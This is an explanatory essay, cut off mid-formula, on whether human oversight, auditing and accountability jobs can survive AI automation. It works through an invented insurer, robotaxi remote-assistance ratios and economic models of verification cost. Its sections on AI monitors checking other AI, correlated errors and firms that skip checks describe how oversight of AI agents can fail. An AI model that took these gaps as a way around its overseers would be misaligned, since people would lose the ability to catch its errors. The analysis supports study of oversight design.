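# Whether human oversight and accountability roles can survive extensive automation of economic work

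## What oversight, accountability and survival mean here

Human oversight means that people monitor an automated system and have the knowledge, authority and time to correct it, override it or stop it. Aviation and nuclear power have relied on it for decades, and the European Union's AI Act now requires it for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. As AI takes over more paid work, many people expect the jobs left to humans to involve supervising the machines, auditing them and answering for what they do. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes experts whose work is already shifting from performing tasks to overseeing what an AI produces. Whether such roles can last depends partly on evidence about how well people check machines and what the law requires. It also depends on what "last" means, and people who disagree about whether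 the roles can last often define the word differently.

### An insurer with 10,000 claims a day

Suppose an insurer uses AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction) to decide 10,000 claims a day. The agents read the documents, check the policy, look for fraud, and pay or refuse each claim. A team of human reviewers looks at some of the decisions. A compliance officer makes sure the process meets the law, an outside auditor examines a sample of files once a year, and a board of directors oversees the whole arrangement.

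The company is invented, but real ones come close. In July 2025 the insurer Allianz launched Project Nemo in Australia to handle claims of up to 500 Australian dollars for food that spoils in a power cut. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes seven agents that divide up the work. They include one that confirms that the policy covers the loss, one that confirms there was a storm, one that looks for fraud, and a last one that writes a summary. The agents finish in less than five minutes, and a person then decides whether to pay. Allianz says it never automates the payout decision. Sellers (2026), writing in the insurance trade press, reports that one American company has automated 55% of its claims from start to finish, with no person making that final decision.

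### Where the people stand

Oversight requires more than a person's presence. Faas and colleagues adopt four conditions from earlier work: an overseer needs the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, self-control (she is not exhausted or drunk), and the motivation to do the job properly. Suppose the insurer's reviewer sees only the agents' own summary of each claim and needs her manager's permission to reverse a refusal. She lacks the means to intervene and probably the knowledge to recognise a problem. Her oversight is nominal, meaning that she formally holds the role but has no real chance of changing the outcome. Oversight is effective when the person's presence measurably improves outcomes or catches errors. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, likewise judge it by whether it makes harm rarer or less severe, which an organisation chart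 cannot show. Even a reviewer with full powers may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when it is wrong or to miss problems it fails to flag.

People can also oversee decisions at different points. In the strictest arrangement, a reviewer approves each decision before the letter goes out. An insurer may confine this to decisions that hurt the customer. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) gives the example of a health insurer whose AI agents assist the claims staff but may not make a consequential decision against a member on their own. Under monitoring, decisions go out without prior approval while people watch them, and those people can pull out a single claim or halt the system if, say, refusals of storm claims double overnight. An auditor reviews decisions after they have gone out. She cannot recall a refusal letter, but she can find that the refusal was wrong,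 which can lead to a payment and a change in the system.

Approving everything is in principle the most thorough of these, but the problem is its verification cost, the cost of checking a machine's output well enough to rely on it. In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or about fifteen seconds an answer. Many tried to check every one and found this both ineffective and frustrating, though the workshops collected participants' experiences and did not test their accuracy. The insurer could save money by having a second AI do the checking, but the second AI may tend to miss the same mistakes the first one makes, a problem called correlated error.

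Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that agents strain every form of oversight that reacts to what a system does. If a person must approve each step, the agent loses the autonomy that made it useful. If people look only at totals, a harmful pattern may become visible only after the harm. They propose adding oversight in advance, in which the person in charge writes down rules, limits and the conditions under which the agent must stop and hand over, then inspects the results and revises the rules. They build on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's description of a supervisor's work, which runs from planning the task and teaching it to the machine, through monitoring and intervening, to learning from what happened. Automation leaves less room for monitoring, so more of the supervisor's work shifts to planning, teaching and learning. At the insurer,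 this might mean a rule that every refusal above $20,000 goes to a person. It would probably also mean fewer supervisors, since a small team can write rules for 10,000 claims about as easily as for 100.

Whatever the arrangement, outsiders need some way to tell whether it exists. Suppose the insurer tells its regulator that a person approves every refusal. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), whose examples include a similar promise about outgoing emails, lists what an auditor needs to test such a statement: the policy, its scope, the records that would settle the matter, who writes those records, and a rule for reaching the verdict. The insurer has to fix all of this beforehand, including whether a half-payment counts as a refusal. If the agents keep the log of human approvals, the auditor has little reason to trust that it is complete.

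### Who answers, who pays, and whether people accept it

Accountability is an actor's duty to explain and justify their conduct to a forum that can question and judge it, with possible consequences for the actor. This is the standard account, set out by the Dutch public-administration scholar Mark Bovens in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). The consequences need only be possible, so a regulator that investigates an insurer and approves of what it finds has still held the insurer to account. If no consequences were possible, Bovens thinks, the actor would merely be supplying information.

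The insurer is involved in several of these relations. The reviewer answers to her manager, the compliance officer to the board, and the company to courts and regulators. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work*, regulators in twelve American states are piloting a tool for assessing how insurers use AI, which should help them ask better questions. Publishing refusal rates on a website provides transparency, but it makes nobody accountable until a particular forum, such as a court or regulator, can demand an explanation.

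Bovens also separates accountability from control, which includes orders, incentives and other ways of directing conduct beforehand and doesn't require anyone to explain themselves. The reviewer who can stop the agents controls them, but they are not necessarily accountable to her. An AI agent can give an explanation when asked, but it is much less clear what facing consequences would mean for one. Accountability comes mostly after the fact, as *An Interactionist View of Accountability* also stresses, though people who expect to be questioned often change their conduct in advance.

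The political scientist Lindberg objects that describing accountability in terms of actors and forums blurs how it differs from other limits on power, and he reports counting well over 100 sub-types and usages in the literature. He has a point, since on a loose reading almost any critic would be a forum. But Bovens also requires that the actor could face consequences, and applying that requirement removes most of the looseness.

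In a large organisation the forum may struggle to find the person responsible, which Bovens discusses as "the problem of many hands". A wrong refusal at the insurer may be partly due to the firm that built the model, the manager who set the fraud threshold, the reviewer who let it through and the compliance officer who approved the process. The forum can judge each of them by their own part, make the person at the top answer for everyone, or hold the organisation itself to account without looking for a responsible individual, as courts and regulators often do. Holding the organisation to account requires no human reviewer, although a person must still speak for the company.

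Liability is the legal duty to pay or to suffer punishment for harm. It may fall on a natural person (a human being) or a legal person (an entity, such as a company, that can own property, sue and be sued). It may also pass to another insurer that has sold cover against it. So if the agents wrongly refuse a claim that no human saw, the company can end up paying even though nobody oversaw the decision. The opposite also happens, when the company blames the reviewer named on the file and she loses her job over a decision she had no power to change. Some writers call her position a moral crumple zone, and Gaube and colleagues warn of oversight that gives people responsibility for preventing harm without the agency to do it.

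A decision is legitimate if it is rightful, or if the people it binds accept it as rightful. These can differ, because customers may put up with a bad system and resent a fair one. A decision can also lack legitimacy when everything else is in order. If the insurer correctly refuses a claim, its auditor is satisfied, and it would have paid at once had the refusal been a mistake, the claimant may still not accept the decision as rightful because she thinks a person should have read her letter.

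### Three ways to survive

Human oversight could survive automation as a task, an office or a workforce. It survives as a task if people still do the checking. It survives as an office if a person must still hold the position, usually because of a human-review mandate (a law or binding rule requiring a person to make, review or be able to override a decision). It survives as a workforce if many people still earn a living from it.

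At the insurer, any one of the office, the task and the workforce can survive without the other two. If a law requires a human to sign every decision, the company could leave the real checking to a second AI and employ a single signatory, who would have just under three seconds per claim in an eight-hour day. The office would survive, but a machine would do the task and the workforce would be one person. If there is no such law, but the company has noticed that two experienced adjusters catch frauds its AI agents miss, people still do part of the task, though nothing obliges the company to keep them next year. The workforce can also survive without the task, since a strict mandate could oblige the company to pay hundreds of reviewers who never change an outcome.

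The number of reviewers depends heavily on how the checking works. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each of the 10,000 claims, the insurer needs about 208 reviewers working eight-hour days. At one minute a claim, it needs 21. If people examine only a 2% sample, at ten minutes each, it needs four or five. All of these count as "keeping humans in the loop", so a company or a legislature can promise that and still leave the number of jobs almost entirely undecided.

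Economists who study automation usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks, each of which goes to a person or a machine, whichever does it more cheaply. Suppose a person costs *w* an hour and completes *h* units of a task in that time, while a machine costs *r* an hour and completes *m*. For work of equal quality, the machine gets the task when *r/m* is smaller than *w/h*. The job then shrinks to the tasks that people still do more cheaply, and employment depends on how long those take and on whether lower costs bring in more business. A person may still do a task that a machine could do more cheaply if human review is mandatory or a customer will pay extra for a person.

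The model works best when tasks can be separated cleanly, and claims handling shows that they may not be. *InsClaimBench* (2026), a test of AI models on insurance claims, splits each decision into whether the contract and claimant qualify, what happened and why, and whether the policy covers it, followed by the amount to pay. These parts depend on many small yes-or-no rules. The best of six AI models judged 95% of individual rules correctly, slightly more than the 94% that four human experts scored on a sample. Yet no AI model got every rule right in more than 37% of claims, while the experts did so in 92% of their sample. The claims were synthetic and the sample was small. Still, on these figures, an insurer that compared people and machines one rule at a time would have given the work to the machine, and most of its claims files would have contained a mistake.

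### How far AI agents have come

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, measures AI models by how long a human programmer would need to do the software tasks the models can complete. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that this figure rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, though METR's range for Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours. In November METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but the models remain weaker at work that calls for judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the results useful.

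AI agents are better at some supervisory tasks than at some hands-on ones. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. Among the kinds of work it singles out, the agents did best at monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, with a success rate of 79%. They succeeded 35% of the time at launching the runs and 25% at writing the code that serves finished models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that human researchers still have to supervise the agents closely, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person considerable effort to fix.

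## The argument that supervision will be automated too

Two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, make the best-known case that human work will move into supervision. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that people's work will increasingly consist of controlling it. The natural reply is that controlling AI is also work, so machines may come to do it as well.

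### A future of control work

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change jobs the way machines changed factory work. Most jobs were manual before the Industrial Revolution, but as machines took over much of that work, people moved to operating, adjusting and watching the machines. Factory workers now monitor assembly lines, program robots, check quality and respond to breakdowns, and they still do some tasks that need more dexterity or thought than a machine has. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to spend more time specifying what the AI should produce. They point out that anyone who has outsourced software development knows that specification takes a surprisingly large part of the effort.

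Narayanan and Kapoor think market forces will drive most of this change, with regulation in support, because "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." Their main evidence is self-driving cars. Waymo reportedly had a cautious safety culture and now leads the industry. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But these are only three companies, and few business errors are as visible as a robotaxi crash. An insurer that wrongly refuses one claim in fifty may lose very little, since many of the customers will never find out. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies often race to the bottom on safety when others bear the losses, as American meatpackers and steamboat operators once did, and they want regulators to shift those losses back to the companies.

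They also concede that a person can't approve everything. If a human must review every action, either the reviewer starts approving actions without scrutiny, partly from fatigue, or the company loses to a less safe rival. They prefer periodic audits, monitoring that alerts a person when something looks wrong, limits on what a system can access, and circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a safety threshold.

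Much of that list consists of machines, including circuit breakers, which need no operator, language models that judge whether a proposed action is safe, and simple, reliable AI systems that oversee more capable ones. These may well help people stay in control, but a company could adopt all of them and employ hardly any controllers. The factory analogy has the same gap, because it describes the kind of work people in factories do now but not how many of them a factory needs. People also got that work partly because the machines of the time couldn't do it.

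### Whether the person still adds anything

Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic because they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use AI. They allow exceptions such as chess, where the machine's speed is decisive, but think most work is different. For example, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

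*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to the essay, objects that the premise is nearly true by construction, because any improvement in the AI also improves the pair. This is a good objection, since a person can always accept the machine's answer, and so the pair need never do worse than the machine alone. But employment depends on whether the pair does better than the machine alone by enough to cover the person's wages.

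In chess, teams of one human and one computer stopped doing better than computers alone. Garry Kasparov promoted such teams after IBM's Deep Blue beat him in 1997, and in 2017 he was still arguing that they beat the strongest computer. According to the reply, the human partner had become useless by about 2013. The team played as well as ever, but the person in it had nothing left to do, like the insurer's reviewer whose oversight is nominal.

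The reply also gives examples that speed doesn't seem to explain. People had stalled at about 40% accuracy in predicting protein structures before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. AI systems have also proved theorems that had occupied mathematicians for years, and one of OpenAI's models disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. Results in mathematics since then have further weakened Narayanan and Kapoor's position.

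These are all fields in which someone can check an answer fairly reliably once it exists. The premise has held up better for open-ended work, where both METR and OpenAI still found AI falling short in late 2026. The reply calls the predictions about forecasting and persuasion "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified", which means some had not yet been falsified. So by late 2026 the premise had failed as a general claim, though it still described much work that depends on judgement. Supervision may not belong in that category, because monitoring training runs was among the things OpenAI's agents did best.

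### The argument, premise by premise

The opposing argument has four premises:

1. A supervisory role is a bundle of tasks: sampling the output, comparing it with a rule, spotting anomalies, intervening and reporting.
2. Machines can come to do each of these tasks.
3. Firms give a task to whatever does it more cheaply at equal quality.
4. The same holds for whoever supervises the supervisor.

If all of them are true, human supervision is a stage that an industry passes through on the way to something else.

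In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan himself suggests, "Maybe jobs aren't mere bundles of tasks." He recalls that in 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would do the job better within five years. Forecasters now expect radiology to grow for decades, and Narayanan sees no identified capability at which radiologists beat AI that would explain this. One possible explanation is that the difficulty lies in putting the tasks together. Something like this happened in the insurance test described earlier, where AI models matched human experts on single rules but fell far behind them on whole claims. But demand for scans may also have grown, or patients and hospitals may want a doctor's name on the report, and in those cases the job could last even if it is just a bundle of tasks.

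The list of tasks also omits deciding what the rule should be. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) observes that computers can invert matrices very fast, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. A defender of the argument can add "choose the rule" and "put the findings together" to the list. That seems fair, but the argument then depends on machines being able to do every item on a longer and harder list.

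Korinek and Juelfs (2022) argue in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* that no physical or economic law stops machines from surpassing human intelligence and dexterity, whereas brain size limits people. Their argument implies that supervision can be automated, but not when it will be. Waymo has already automated part of the supervision of its robotaxis. According to its *Advice, not control* (2026), remote staff do not continuously monitor the cars. When a car detects that it needs help, it sends a request, a person gives advice, and the software can use the advice or reject it. The software therefore detects the problem and makes the final decision about what the car does, while the person still interprets the confusing scene.

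The premise about cost assumes that a machine checks as well as a person, which is hard to establish. A firm needs some way of checking both, and correlated errors can make a machine checker look better than it is, because nobody sees the mistakes it misses. The economist Christian Catalini and colleagues have modeled the gap between the cost of doing work and the cost of verifying it. Uncertainty about quality might lead a careful firm to keep its human checkers for years, while a careless firm might replace them before the machine is as good, particularly if the mistakes harm its customers rather than the firm. Mandates and customers' preferences can also lead firms to keep human checkers even when machines cost less.

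Automating supervision could eliminate most supervisory jobs without reaching the top of the hierarchy. Suppose each supervisor can handle *n* AI agents, each manager can handle *n* supervisors, and so on up. Then *N* agents need *N/n* + *N/n*² + … people, or about *N*/(*n* − 1). With 10,000 agents and *n* = 40, that is 250 front-line supervisors and about six people above them, so automating only the front line would eliminate about 97% of the supervisory jobs. Automation may never reach the top, because an owner still has to want something from the system and decide whether it is delivering. That would preserve a role, perhaps a powerful one, for a handful of people.

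### What the remaining work would pay

Korinek and Juelfs imagine an extreme case, an economy in which one worker must press the machines' on-switch every morning. Labour is still essential because nothing happens without it, yet the wage falls below what a person needs to live on because a second worker adds almost nothing. The example is a reason to doubt that being indispensable as a group protects people's pay.

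The on-switch illustrates the last of their three concerns. First, technological progress may save labour and so reduce wages, as they think it already has for many less-educated American workers. Second, machines may become perfect substitutes for people, meaning that enough extra machines could replace any amount of labour without reducing output. Formally, if *F*(*ℓ*, *m*) is output with labour *ℓ* and machines *m*, then for any *ℓ* there is some Δ*m* such that *F*(0, *m* + Δ*m*) ≥ *F*(*ℓ*, *m*). Third, labour may become economically redundant. In the strong version, machines can do every job for less than it costs to keep a worker alive. In the weak version, which covers the on-switch, some jobs still need people, but an additional worker produces less than it costs to keep that worker alive.

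Machines that substitute perfectly for labour would not make it redundant while they were expensive, but their price might fall quickly. If replacing a worker in the most expensive use costs *c*ₘ, subsistence costs *c*₀, and the price of the machines halves every two years, labour becomes redundant after 2 log₂(*c*ₘ/*c*₀) years. In Korinek and Juelfs's example, replacement costs a billion dollars and subsistence costs a thousand, so this takes about 40 years, provided the halving continues throughout.

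Korinek and Juelfs answer several objections. Their concern is that new jobs would not pay a living wage, so they don't assume a fixed amount of work, an idea economists rightly reject. Optimists can point to history, since 63.5% of American employment in 2018 was in job titles that did not exist in 1940. Korinek and Juelfs reply that this pattern covers only about 250 years, before which living standards for much of humanity hardly changed. Others object that an economy needs workers with wages to buy its products, but people can spend income from capital or benefits, and machines can produce goods for other machines.

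The objection most relevant to supervision concerns what Korinek and Juelfs call nostalgic jobs, such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers, in which people hire a human because they want a human. Such jobs can keep wages up only if people can tell a human from a machine, still prefer the human when the machine's record is as good or better, and have enough income to pay for that preference. Korinek and Juelfs doubt the preference would survive, and suggest that well-calibrated artificial judges might be both more accurate and more humane. The more consistently a machine outperforms human judges, the more defendants lose by having a human one. Even so, a preference that some people hold strongly could support a fair number of jobs, and Korinek and Juelfs's analysis allows for this.

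Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a less bleak conclusion about wages. He supposes that computers can do every kind of work given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. He separates bottleneck work, which must expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. In the long run computers do all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them, and some supplementary work may be done only by people. The wage for a skill cannot exceed the value of the computing power needed to replicate the worker at the most computationally demanding task that the skill covers.

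Supervision could be either bottleneck or supplementary work under his distinction. He lists decision making as a possible bottleneck and judicial work as possibly supplementary. A manager who checks AI decisions might then work alongside computers that do the same job, and earn the value of the compute she saves. A human judge might have no machine competitors but earn less than it would cost to replicate her work, since otherwise it would be profitable to automate it. Neither wage keeps up with economic growth.

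Restrepo shows that labour's share of income tends to zero, because it cannot exceed human compute as a fraction of all compute. He cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second for one brain. At the top of that range, ten billion people could perform 10²⁸ operations a second, compared with an estimated long-run capacity of 10⁵⁴ for the economy's computers. These figures are very uncertain, but the gap is so large that the uncertainty barely matters. Yet Restrepo also shows that total wages stay at least as high as before AI. A group of workers could in principle withdraw and produce as they did before, so in an efficient market they must earn at least that much.

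Restrepo disagrees with Korinek and Juelfs on this point. The withdrawal argument holds if labour and compute are the only scarce resources. Restrepo acknowledges that wages could fall if people must also compete with data centres for land and energy, but he thinks this effect would be limited because AI would help expand the supply of both. The guarantee also applies only to workers as a group, so a displaced claims reviewer can lose even if the group gains.

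Some people hope that comparative advantage will preserve human work, but it could leave people with jobs that pay too little to live on. Comparative advantage is the principle that two parties gain from trade when each concentrates on what it gives up least to produce, even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can decide 1,000 claims or audit 100, and a person can decide 10 or audit 5. For each audit, the AI gives up 10 decisions and the person gives up 2, so the person should audit. But if an hour of the AI costs $2, an audit by the AI costs 2 cents, and nobody will pay the person more than 10 cents an hour for doing five of them. Her wage would be $10 an hour if compute were scarce enough for an hour of the AI to cost $200, which is why Restrepo ties wages to the value of compute.

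Korinek and Juelfs add that trade theory takes the existence of the trading countries for granted, whereas workers need enough income to survive. Restrepo's correction is that full specialisation need not happen. A very large country can produce both goods itself and so fix their relative price, and AI plays that role in his model.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give the optimists their best economic argument. In their model, tasks are weak links: output depends most on the scarcest task, and more of the others can't make up for it. Even infinite productivity at all the tasks cognitive workers now do, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise GDP by less than a fifth. If people must always do some small set of tasks, labour's share of income eventually rises to 100%, because everything else becomes so cheap. If machines eventually do everything, labour's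 share falls to zero. In an intermediate case, it stays roughly stable.

If AI control is a weak link that people alone can provide, then, control work could be well paid and plentiful. But Jones and Tonetti don't show that it is one. Their examples of tasks that may stay human for decades include calming a dementia patient through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Their history also suggests how strong the pressure to automate weak links is. They estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. (To find out which tasks had been automated and when, they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a measurement they themselves call "heroic", so the exact figure deserves some caution.)

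Weak links also explain how a machine can do most of the work and earn little of the income. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* gives the example of computers, which do an enormous number of tasks but take up a small part of household budgets because computing is cheap. Restrepo concludes that compute would earn most of the income because he assumes that it can eventually do every task. Whether supervisors become rich or lose their jobs depends largely on whether compute can eventually do all of their work.

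### A small share can be a lot of people

If the human share of work collapsed, the number of human workers wouldn't necessarily fall, since the total amount of work can grow. Nottingham, in a Substack post, roughly estimates that about 4 billion people now work alongside machines that do the work of 100 billion more, so people already do only about 4% of the total. If the total grew to the equivalent of a trillion workers, those 4 billion people would be 0.4% of it (0.04% in the post, by mistake), and all of them could be managing, overseeing or monitoring machines.

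The arithmetic is right and corrects a common mistake, but it shows only that full employment in supervision is possible, not that it is likely. One commenter on the post objects that there would have to be enough important jobs that AI can't do, and considers this a strict requirement. The scenario has one person for every 250 machine workers. If a supervisor can handle 10,000, the same trillion machine workers need only about 100 million people. Supervisory jobs therefore grow only if the number of machines grows faster than the number each supervisor can handle. Even then, the number of jobs doesn't determine what they pay.

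### Robotaxis, code and job adverts

Robotaxis provide the clearest figures on how many machines one person can oversee. On 17 February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any moment, a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, and over 400,000 rides a week. That is about 43 vehicles per agent, though the number on the road is lower because some of the fleet is always parked or charging. Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock takes roughly 300 full-time staff working 40 hours a week. Waymo provides about 34 rides for each hour an agent works, while a taxi driver might manage two or three an hour. These figures leave out cleaners, mechanics and other staff, but remote assistance plainly needs only a small fraction of the workers that driving would.

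The number of vehicles each operator supervises has also been growing. Elektroniktidningen's *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026), a Swedish trade-press report, gives the Chinese company WeRide's figure as 40 vehicles per operator in 2025, up from 10 a year earlier. At that rate, a fleet must quadruple in a year to keep all its operators employed. Another Chinese company, Pony.ai, has 20 vehicles per operator, and WeRide's own service in Saudi Arabia has three, so the ratio depends heavily on local conditions. Regulation can also affect it. According to Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, partly out of concern for taxi drivers' jobs, but have since loosened the requirement.

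These ratios are a poor measure of how much the people contribute. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven American companies his staff asked refused to disclose how often remote operators step in. An average also hides the busiest hours. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, requests from stranded Waymo cars overwhelmed the company's remote team, according to Thubron's *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team*. A company needs more staff than the average suggests if it wants to avoid leaving cars stranded at junctions during emergencies.

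Markey's staff also report that federal investigators found a Waymo car had illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote agent gave it wrong information. Companies had assured the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The incident is a problem for both sides of the argument, because the human supervisor made the error and the car that was supposed to check the advice failed to catch it.

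In software, AI already does much of the work that people might supervise. *AI is Not Normal Technology* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has written about 90% of its own code. That figure doesn't show how the code is reviewed. If engineers read every change, checking has become most of their job, much as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. If a second AI reads the changes and people look only at the ones it flags, much of the review has been automated too. Formal verification, in which software proves that code meets its specification, also automates checking for code that someone can specify precisely. People still have to write the specification, or at least agree to it.

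Job adverts so far provide only thin evidence on whether oversight work is growing. *From Automation-Induced Job Loss to a Supervisory Economy?* (2026) reports sustained growth in Australian, German and American adverts for jobs whose core duties are supervising, auditing or interpreting AI systems, such as "algorithmic-risk manager". Its statistical analysis of 12 economies from 2014 to 2023 finds that the share of senior and middle managers had no significant effect on unemployment or on how AI affected unemployment. Managers are a poor proxy for people who check AI, the data end before AI agents became common, and two of the paper's four reviewers did not approve it. The adverts may also have grown from a very small base, so the jobs could still be few.

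Better vacancy data would still not settle what happens in the long run. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls findings from current data "necessarily weak signals about the future", and Jones and Tonetti's simulations give some support to this view. If AI continues the historical pace of automation, their simulated economy grows along almost the same path for the next 75 years whether machines eventually take over every task or people keep a few permanently.

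## When it pays to have a person check the machine

How long a firm keeps paying people to check its machines depends on what each check costs and how much it saves. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build a model around these two amounts in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* and conclude that human checking will limit how much useful work AI agents can do, and that firms left to themselves will pay for too little checking.

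### Cheap work and expensive checks

Imagine every task in the economy in a line, from the easiest to automate to the hardest, each with a position *i* between 0 and 1. In the simplest version of the model, a machine does task *i* at a cost of

*A*(*i*) = *i*/*K*,

where *K* combines computing power with accumulated knowledge. Firms automate the task if this is less than *w*, the wage of the person who would otherwise do it. They therefore automate a share *wK* of all tasks, up to 100%. If *w* is 1, machines do 40% of tasks when *K* is 0.4, and all of them once *K* reaches 1.

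Having a person check the task costs

*H*(*i*) = *w* × *t*(*i*)/*S*,

where *t*(*i*) is how long a mistake takes to show itself and *S* is the checker's experience. A programmer learns in milliseconds that code doesn't compile. A venture capitalist may wait years to learn that an investment was bad, and whoever approved it is responsible the whole time, so Catalini and colleagues count the wait as part of the cost even if the reading took an hour. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often tell how a decision will turn out without waiting.

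More computing power makes the work cheaper, but it doesn't by itself make the human check cheaper, because *K* doesn't appear in the second formula.

The last ingredient is the verification budget, *B*, the most a firm will pay to check a task. Comparing the two costs with *w* and *B* gives four regimes. The names come from the model, and the insurance examples are only guesses at what would fall where:

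- The safe industrial zone: the machine is cheaper than a person, and the firm can afford to check it. Paying a $200 claim for spoiled food probably belongs here.
- The runaway risk zone: the machine is cheaper, but a check costs more than the budget. Pricing a thirty-year policy might be an example, since nobody will know for decades whether the price was right.
- The human artisan zone: a person is still cheaper, and the firm can afford a check, as when an adjuster climbs onto a damaged roof.
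- The pure tacit zone: the machine is too expensive and so is the check, as perhaps when a director decides whether to enter a new market.

In the runaway risk zone, firms use the machine anyway and skip the check. Catalini and colleagues track this with the "measurability gap", the share of tasks that machines do more cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. Suppose machines are cheaper for 70% of tasks, people can afford to check 50%, and 35% fall in both groups. The gap is 20 points, but machines do 35% of all tasks unchecked. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the unchecked share drives the risk, and that the gap can be negative even when some machine work goes unchecked.

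They prove that as *K* grows, machines become cheaper at every task, while the share of machine work that people check can never exceed the share they can afford to check. That follows directly from the two formulas. They also say the gap is destined to widen, which the proof doesn't establish. Better monitoring tools could shorten *t*, training could raise *S*, and a legislature could raise *B*. Whether these changes would keep up with *K* is an empirical question, and the model includes no estimate of how fast they or *K* would grow.

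Part of the conclusion is also true by definition. Catalini and colleagues count a check as human work only while nobody has found a way to measure what it tests for. Once a program can run the check, they reclassify it as execution, which machines may do. People will therefore have something to check as long as some things can't be measured. Catalini and colleagues admit that there are fewer and fewer such things and that the human advantage in checking them is "precarious". If everything could be measured, their model would look like Restrepo's economy, in which computers eventually do all the bottleneck work.

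### What a review is worth to the insurer

In the simplest version the budget is fixed. Catalini and colleagues later let the firm choose it, by minimising the cost of checking plus the liability it expects from work that nobody checked:

*C*(*B*) + *ℓ*(1 − *τ*)(1 − *s*(*B*))*L*.

Here *C*(*B*) is spending on checks, *ℓ* is how much of the harm the firm must pay for, *τ* is how closely the agents' behaviour matches what people intended (1 is perfect), *s*(*B*) is the share of the agents' work that gets a proper check, and *L* is the amount of work they do. The firm spends until another dollar on checks saves a dollar of liability. The budget therefore rises with liability and the volume of work, and falls as the agents improve.

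A much simplified version of the invented insurer from earlier shows the size of these effects. Suppose its agents make mistakes on 2% of claims, each mistake costs $500, and a human reviewer costs $3 a claim and catches half the mistakes. A review then prevents an average loss of 0.02 × $500 × 0.5 = $5, so the insurer keeps the reviewers.

| | Mistakes | Share of loss the insurer bears | Value of a review to the insurer | Decision at $3 a review |
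|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 100% | $5.00 | Keep |
| Better agents | 0.5% | 100% | $1.25 | Drop |
| Weaker liability | 2% | 40% | $2.00 | Drop |

The insurer stops reviewing when mistakes fall below 1.2% of claims or its share of the loss falls below 60%, if everything else stays at its starting value.

The insurer drops its reviewers in both of the last two rows, but this is a problem only when liability is weak. When the agents improve, a review prevents $1.25 of harm for $3, and the money would do more good elsewhere. When liability is weak, a review still prevents $5 of harm for $3. By dropping it, the insurer saves $3 a claim and bears $2 more in losses, so it gains $1 while its customers lose $3. Over 10,000 claims a day, the insurer gains $10,000 and its customers lose $30,000. Catalini and colleagues prove more generally that firms check too little when they bear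 only part of the harm. A fine for skipping reviews would change the insurer's decision, as would a rule making it pay the whole loss.

Some claims are still worth reviewing even if the average claim is not. If the software gets 0.5% of claims wrong, reviewing a claim where a mistake would cost $20,000 is worth $50. And if software can pick out the riskiest tenth of claims, and these contain 60% of the mistakes, then 3% of them are wrong and reviewing each is worth $7.50. The insurer should keep reviewing those 1,000 claims and stop reviewing the other 9,000. If each $3 review takes five minutes, people would still review claims, but the insurer would need about ten reviewers instead of about 104.

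This calculation leaves out delay, which can cost more than the reviewer. If a person takes until tomorrow to approve a payment, the company may lose the customer to one that pays in five minutes. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* warns that current institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough, and expects some to become agent-only where agents are faster or cheaper.

### Where the checkers come from

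So far the reviewer's skill has been a given. Catalini and colleagues think automation will wear it away, in two ways.

The first they call the missing junior loop. People learn to spot a bad claim by handling thousands of ordinary ones, and if agents handle the ordinary ones, nobody gets the practice. In the model, experience changes at the rate

d*S*/d*t* = *M* + *P* − *dS*,

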